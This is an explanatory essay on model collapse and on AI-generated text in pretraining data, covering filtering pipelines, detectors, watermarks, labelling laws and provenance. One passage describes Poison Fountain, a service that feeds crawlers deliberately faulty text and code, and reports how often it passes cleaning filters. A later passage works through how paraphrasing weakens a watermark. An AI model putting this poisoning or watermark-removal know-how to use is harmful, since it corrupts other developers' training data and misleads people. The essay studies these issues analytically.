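The bell-curve example meets some of these definitions but not others, because its variance and rare cases vanish while its error stays bounded. The expected error, measured as the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, never exceeds twice the original variance. Shumailov and colleagues' theorem estimates variance by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. The variance still shrinks to zero, but the expected error grows without limit. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, this happens because the mean drifts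 away, and has nothing to do with the lost tails.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same result. When Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator partly on synthetic faces, its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

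Schaeffer and colleagues then gave most weight to studies that resemble real pretraining, in which data sets grow, filters improve and developers keep old data. They concluded that a catastrophic or endless rise in error is unlikely, but that models will lose some rare cases, at an unknown rate. Two of them had also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they were partly evaluating their own work. Still, they are right that developers keep their old data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, say collapse is generally considered irreversible. That is true of a model that keeps training on its own output, but a developer who has kept the original data can train a new model.

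### Evidence from web data

Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a 2024 report on building a pretraining set from Common Crawl, provides the most direct test on real web pages. The team trained 192 models, two for each of 96 snapshots from 2013 to April 2024, and compared their scores on standard benchmarks. They also counted phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", as a rough sign of AI text. The counts were flat until early 2023 and then rose steeply, yet models trained on the latest snapshots did well. Hugging Face concluded that the AI text was at least not doing drastic harm.

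This evidence is reassuring but limited. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 27 billion tokens, and Hugging Face says much larger training runs might turn out differently. The phrase count misses AI text without those phrases and includes human text with them. Scores also varied between snapshots for reasons the team couldn't identify, which could hide a modest effect. The team had already removed duplicates and obvious junk, so the result applies to filtered pages. Benchmark averages also may not reveal the loss of rare knowledge.

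There was also much less AI text at the time. Growth rates measured in Common Crawl imply that about 7% of pages contained AI text in April 2024, less than a third of the latest estimate. Repeating the test on snapshots from 2025 and 2026 would show whether the result still holds.

*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, 2026) studied continual pretraining, in which developers pretrain an existing model further on new text. Its testing framework, collapsebench, runs the full cycle of generating synthetic text, selecting from it and training on the result. When synthetic text made up a high share of the training data, accuracy fell consistently from round to round. Selecting the synthetic text with realistic filters reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Continual pretraining is closer to industry practice than fine-tuning OPT-125m, but the study didn't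 establish what happens at the lower synthetic shares found on the web.

Most experiments follow one model trained on its own output, whereas the web mixes the output of many. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent models as a network in which each model is linked to those that learn from it. They say a model has collapsed when it does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. Whether that happens depends on which models learn from which. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if that data traces back to stable sources such as human text. A model with a good source can still collapse if it also learns from one trained only on its own output.

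Wu and colleagues proved this for linear regression and, with very large samples, for a broader class of statistical models. If it carries over to language models, the web is fairly safe as long as the models adding text to it keep learning from human writing.

### Synthetic data made on purpose

Developers also generate training data deliberately, and this AI text can improve a model. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues had language models rewrite web pages in different formats. For each format, they trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original web text, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

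| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Half rewritten as maths problems | 15.31 |
| Half rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as lists of questions and answers (FAQs) | 14.45 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM, the best ordinary web collection | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as extracted knowledge | 11.81 |
| High-quality FineWeb pages, the source of the rewrites | 11.82 |
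| Low-quality FineWeb pages | 8.83 |

Some formats did worse than DCLM, but even the weakest matched the pages it was rewritten from. The rewriting model didn't need to be large. For maths problems, one with a billion parameters gave better results than one with 27 billion. Part of the gain may come from practice for the tests, which include maths word problems and questions about tables.

This differs from slop because each rewrite starts from a page the team selected for quality, so the source supplies the information and the model mainly changes its form. The researchers also keep original text in the mix and compare formats by training models on them, so they can drop the ones that don't help. Content farm publishers take none of these steps. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that training on more and more synthetic data requires verification.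 Three of them also worked on *Strong Model Collapse*.

The lowest score in the table came from low-quality web pages that no model had rewritten, most of them probably from before ChatGPT.

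## Keeping human and AI text apart in training data

None of the usual steps for cleaning web text checks whether a person or an AI wrote a page. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe these steps in unusual detail in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They built Hugging Face's FineWeb dataset and tested each choice by training small models on the resulting data.

### From crawl to training set

Common Crawl stores each page as HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page. Penedo and colleagues used trafilatura to extract the main text and leave out most menus and boilerplate. They then blocked adult sites, kept pages that a language classifier scored as probably English, and dropped pages with heavy repetition or other signs of junk, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

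Next they removed near-duplicates. Their measure of similarity, *s*, is the share of distinct five-word sequences that two pages have in common. Comparing every pair directly would take far too long, so a method called MinHash reduces each page to 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. Any one number matches between two pages with probability *s*. The team treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group, so the chance of catching a pair is:

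1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

That comes to 77% for pages that share three-quarters of their sequences, but only 5% for pages that share half. Copies of an article mostly disappear, but two articles that a chatbot wrote from the same prompt in different words would usually both stay.

Further rules removed pages with, for example, few lines ending in punctuation or too many short lines, leaving FineWeb with 15 trillion tokens. Chatbots write in complete, punctuated sentences, so their output should pass these rules at least as easily as human text.

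Many developers add a quality classifier, a small model that scores every page. To build FineWeb-Edu, a more strictly filtered version of the FineWeb dataset, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a classifier to reproduce those ratings and kept pages scoring at least 3. This left only 1.3 trillion tokens, but a model trained on them scored 57% on a set of school science questions, compared with 46% for one trained on FineWeb.

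Other classifiers learn from examples of good and bad pages, and many of the good examples are AI-generated. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM collection, took half of its 200,000 good examples from OpenHermes 2.5. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes OpenHermes 2.5 as a synthetic dataset. In *GneissWeb* (2025), 95% of the good examples were AI-generated, mostly textbooks, blog posts and stories from the model Mixtral.

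Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone affects classifier scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Average scores rose on all three classifiers. On FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the average rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted. Some of those pages may have deserved acceptance, since a clearer layout can make the same facts easier to learn. Polishing slop can therefore help it pass a filter, but most of the rewritten pages were still rejected.

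False content is harder to catch. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers generated text and code with deliberate errors. About two-thirds of the code samples they audited had defects, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public cleaning pipeline, close to the 95.0% for real code. FineWeb's steps kept 13% of the service's text but only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation. DCLM's full pipeline rejected nearly all of the text from both sources, but its classifier alone rated 42.6% of the poisoned text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. Poison Fountain is sabotage, so it is a harsher test than ordinary slop, but an accidental error in a fluent article would be just as hard for these filters to detect.

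### AI text in DeepSeek's training data

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has acknowledged AI text in the pretraining data of V3-Base, the large model on which it built R1. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) states that the company trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. But some of those web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly.

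DeepSeek had reason to stress that this was accidental. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

Outsiders can't check how much AI text there was. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the training set at 14.8 trillion tokens but doesn't give the AI share. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data, partly because DeepSeek doesn't say which material it crawled and which came from existing datasets. The admission shows that AI text gets into training data and that a developer can build a strong model anyway, but not whether the model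 would have been better without that text.

### Text from before ChatGPT

The simplest way to avoid AI text is to filter by date. Common Crawl dates its snapshots, and a page in a snapshot from before November 2022 is almost certainly free of chatbot text, although people were already posting a little output from earlier models. A date printed on a live page is weaker evidence, because the owner may have rewritten the page since.

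People often compare archives of text from before AI content became widespread to low-background steel. Nuclear tests from 1945 onwards released radioactive particles into the air, and traces of them got into new steel because steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore salvaged older steel, some of it from sunken warships. Nobody can make more of either the older steel or the older text. But airborne radiation fell after countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, and new steel is now clean enough for most uses, whereas the AI share of the web is still rising. Archived text also goes out of date in a way that steel does not, since text from 2022 contains nothing about later events, laws or software.

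In September 2024, Robyn Speer announced that wordfreq, a database of how often people use words in more than 40 languages, would get no more updates. Its data stops at 2021. One reason was that generative AI had polluted the web text it relied on, for instance by inflating the count of "delve". Another was that Twitter and Reddit had closed off or begun charging for data that was once free. Wordfreq needed text written by people because it was meant to measure how people write, whereas a pretraining set can tolerate some AI text as long as the model still learns what it needs.

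Using date to separate human from AI text also favours firms that collected their data early. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, predicted that AI text would give an advantage to firms that had already crawled the web, and reported AI startups "hammering the Internet Archive for training data".

### Filtering by detector

Newer text needs another test. A developer could run a detector on every page and delete what it flags. Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages contain AI text, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. It would remove 192 of the AI pages and about 15 human ones, or 2% of the human pages. The share of pages containing AI text would fall from 24% to 6%.

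This trade is worse than it looks because the 2% loss of human pages is uneven. Open Pangram's false positives were far more common on bilingual pages, and a developer who deleted everything it flagged would lose more than a quarter of the human writing on those pages.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on manuscripts by non-native English speakers from a professional editing service. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots could have had much influence, the false-positive rate ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a test based on simple word statistics. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used predictability test, flagged 25%. Professional editing by native speakers raised that to 32% but cut another detector's rate from 17% to 8%, so detectors can respond in opposite ways to the same change in style, even when the author and content stay the same.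 The study had no native-speaker manuscripts for comparison and used the detectors' public settings, so it is stronger evidence that some detectors are unreliable on this writing than that they wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than native speakers.

The evidence is thinner for autistic writers. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. They inferred who was autistic from the forum, and results from a 2019 detector are weak evidence about current ones. A gap of half a percentage point would remove few extra posts from a training set, though it matters more for a student accused of cheating.

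A poor detector would remove human text with unusual phrasing or minority styles, the same rare cases that are at risk from model collapse. A cautious detector like Binoculars rarely mistakes human writing for AI text, but it lets much more AI text through. Neither kind separates careful AI text from slop.

### Watermarks and signed files

Developers could avoid much of this guesswork by marking text as they generate it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set out one method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At each step, software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into green and red tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more probable. Readers see ordinary text. Someone with the key can rebuild every division and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time and *G* of *T* tokens are green, the test score is:

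*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

Text without a watermark scores zero on average. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, the score, *z*, is 5.7. About one unwatermarked text in 130 million would score that high by chance.

Editing weakens the mark because changing a word can alter its colour and the division used for the next word. If a paraphrase preserves the colours of 30% of the tokens and makes the rest random, the expected number of green tokens drops from 140 to 112 and *z* drops to 1.7, a score that about one unmarked text in 20 would reach. With 2,000 tokens and the same degree of paraphrase, *z* would still be 5.4, so the mark can remain detectable in a long text after edits that would hide it in a short one. The method also works poorly where only one next word is sensible, as in quotations and much computer code.

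A bigger limit is that text carries a watermark only if the model's operator adds one. Anyone can run an open-weight model without a watermark, or use it to paraphrase text from a watermarked model. Companies also use different schemes and keys, so a developer cleaning a crawl would need access to a detector for each. A watermark is strong evidence that text is AI-generated, but text without one could still have come from a model.

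C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed record to a file. The record lists how someone made and edited the file and includes a digital fingerprint of its contents. If anyone changes the contents without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. The standard suits photographs and video better than web text, because a paragraph copied from a chatbot into a web page loses any such record. People can also remove the record, for instance by taking a screenshot. A valid signature identifies who vouched for the file but doesn't prove that its contents are true.

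### Labelling laws

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that it is detectable as AI-made. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The rule exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied, as well as some uses in law enforcement. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027.

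A separate rule in Article 50 requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Slop by definition lacks that review, but much of it is recipes, product pages and celebrity gossip, which may not count as matters of public interest. The disclosure also does not have to be machine-readable, so a crawler could easily miss it.

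China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put visible or audible labels on content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the metadata of the files they generate. The hidden label states that AI made the content, identifies the provider and gives a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell users when content is AI-generated or suspected to be. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must first make the user responsible for labelling it and keep a record for at least six months.

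Both laws have the same weakness as ways to identify AI text in training data. Web publishers mostly paste plain text, which carries no file metadata, so only a watermark in the wording could remain after pasting. Neither law can mark AI text published before it took effect.

### Documented and licensed sources

A developer can also start with collections that have documented origins. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company PleIAs and several universities, lists three pretraining sets with stricter standards of openness and provenance: KL3M, Common Pile and Common Corpus. Other developers buy access to human-made collections. Aaron Snoswell, of Queensland University of Technology, cites OpenAI's deals with Shutterstock, the Associated Press and News Corp, which own large collections that aren't readily available on the public web.

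Records are often poor, however. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI datasets, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites omitted licence information for more than 70% of them, and that error rates exceeded 50%. Even a correct licence wouldn't show whether a text's author used a chatbot, because it only covers who may use the text.

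Good sources are also blocking AI crawlers. The Initiative's 2024 audit examined C4, a widely used pretraining set drawn from Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues cite the audit's finding that over 28% of C4's most actively maintained, critical sources became fully off-limits to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, more than a million customers of the web-services company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers. Slop publishers have less reason to block crawlers, so the pages that remain open may have a higher proportion of AI text than the web as a whole.

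### The dispute over provenance

"Model Collapse Is Already Happening, We Just Pretend It Isn't", a March 2026 blog post in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that tracking the provenance of text is essential because detection of AI text is failing. The post, as quoted by Mind Matters, describes the damage as text that still reads well but carries less information per sentence, like a photocopy of a photocopy.

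The post's photocopy comparison doesn't fit the web, where AI text mixes with human text, as researchers said in *The Collapse of GPT*, a news article in the same magazine, *Communications of the ACM*. Its claim about detection is also too broad, because detectors can remove a good deal of AI text in bulk, even though they can't certify a single page as human. But the post's case is stronger than its title suggests. Poison Fountain's output got past filters that check only the form of text, and knowing its source would have been enough to exclude it.

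The opposing view is that developers should keep any text that helps a model, whoever wrote it. *It's All Training* supports this with an experiment in which researchers generated almost 80 billion tokens of text, mainly from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and trained a 600-million-parameter model on them. They also trained two matching models, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The model trained on synthetic text scored 16 to 17 points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even after the others had extra training in the answer format.

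That comparison doesn't justify training on AI text of unknown origin, though. The team knew the source of every passage and compared its synthetic set with curated text, not with slop. The model also scored well below a similar-sized rival on tests where broad web knowledge helps, which the researchers attribute to their limited set of sources.

Software that cleans web text for training is making human authorship harder to define. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to keep, edit, delete or rewrite each crawled page. Models pretrained on the resulting text scored 3.8% to 4.7% better than those trained on the strongest alternative. Developers who want such gains can't insist on purely human wording, but they could still record which page each rewrite came from.

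Filtering might also matter less as training runs grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl would eventually outperform those trained on the filtered versions it tested, though this could take a huge amount of computing, up to about 10³⁰ operations. The pages dated from before 2023, so the projection can't show how models would perform if trained on a web full of AI text.

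Experiments support selecting training text for usefulness more strongly than selecting it for human authorship, but only for the kinds of usefulness that developers measure. A model can score higher on a benchmark while learning a false date that none of the questions cover. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking factual claims, testing code, and using public reports of poisoned sites to identify pages whose wording doesn't show that they are poisoned.
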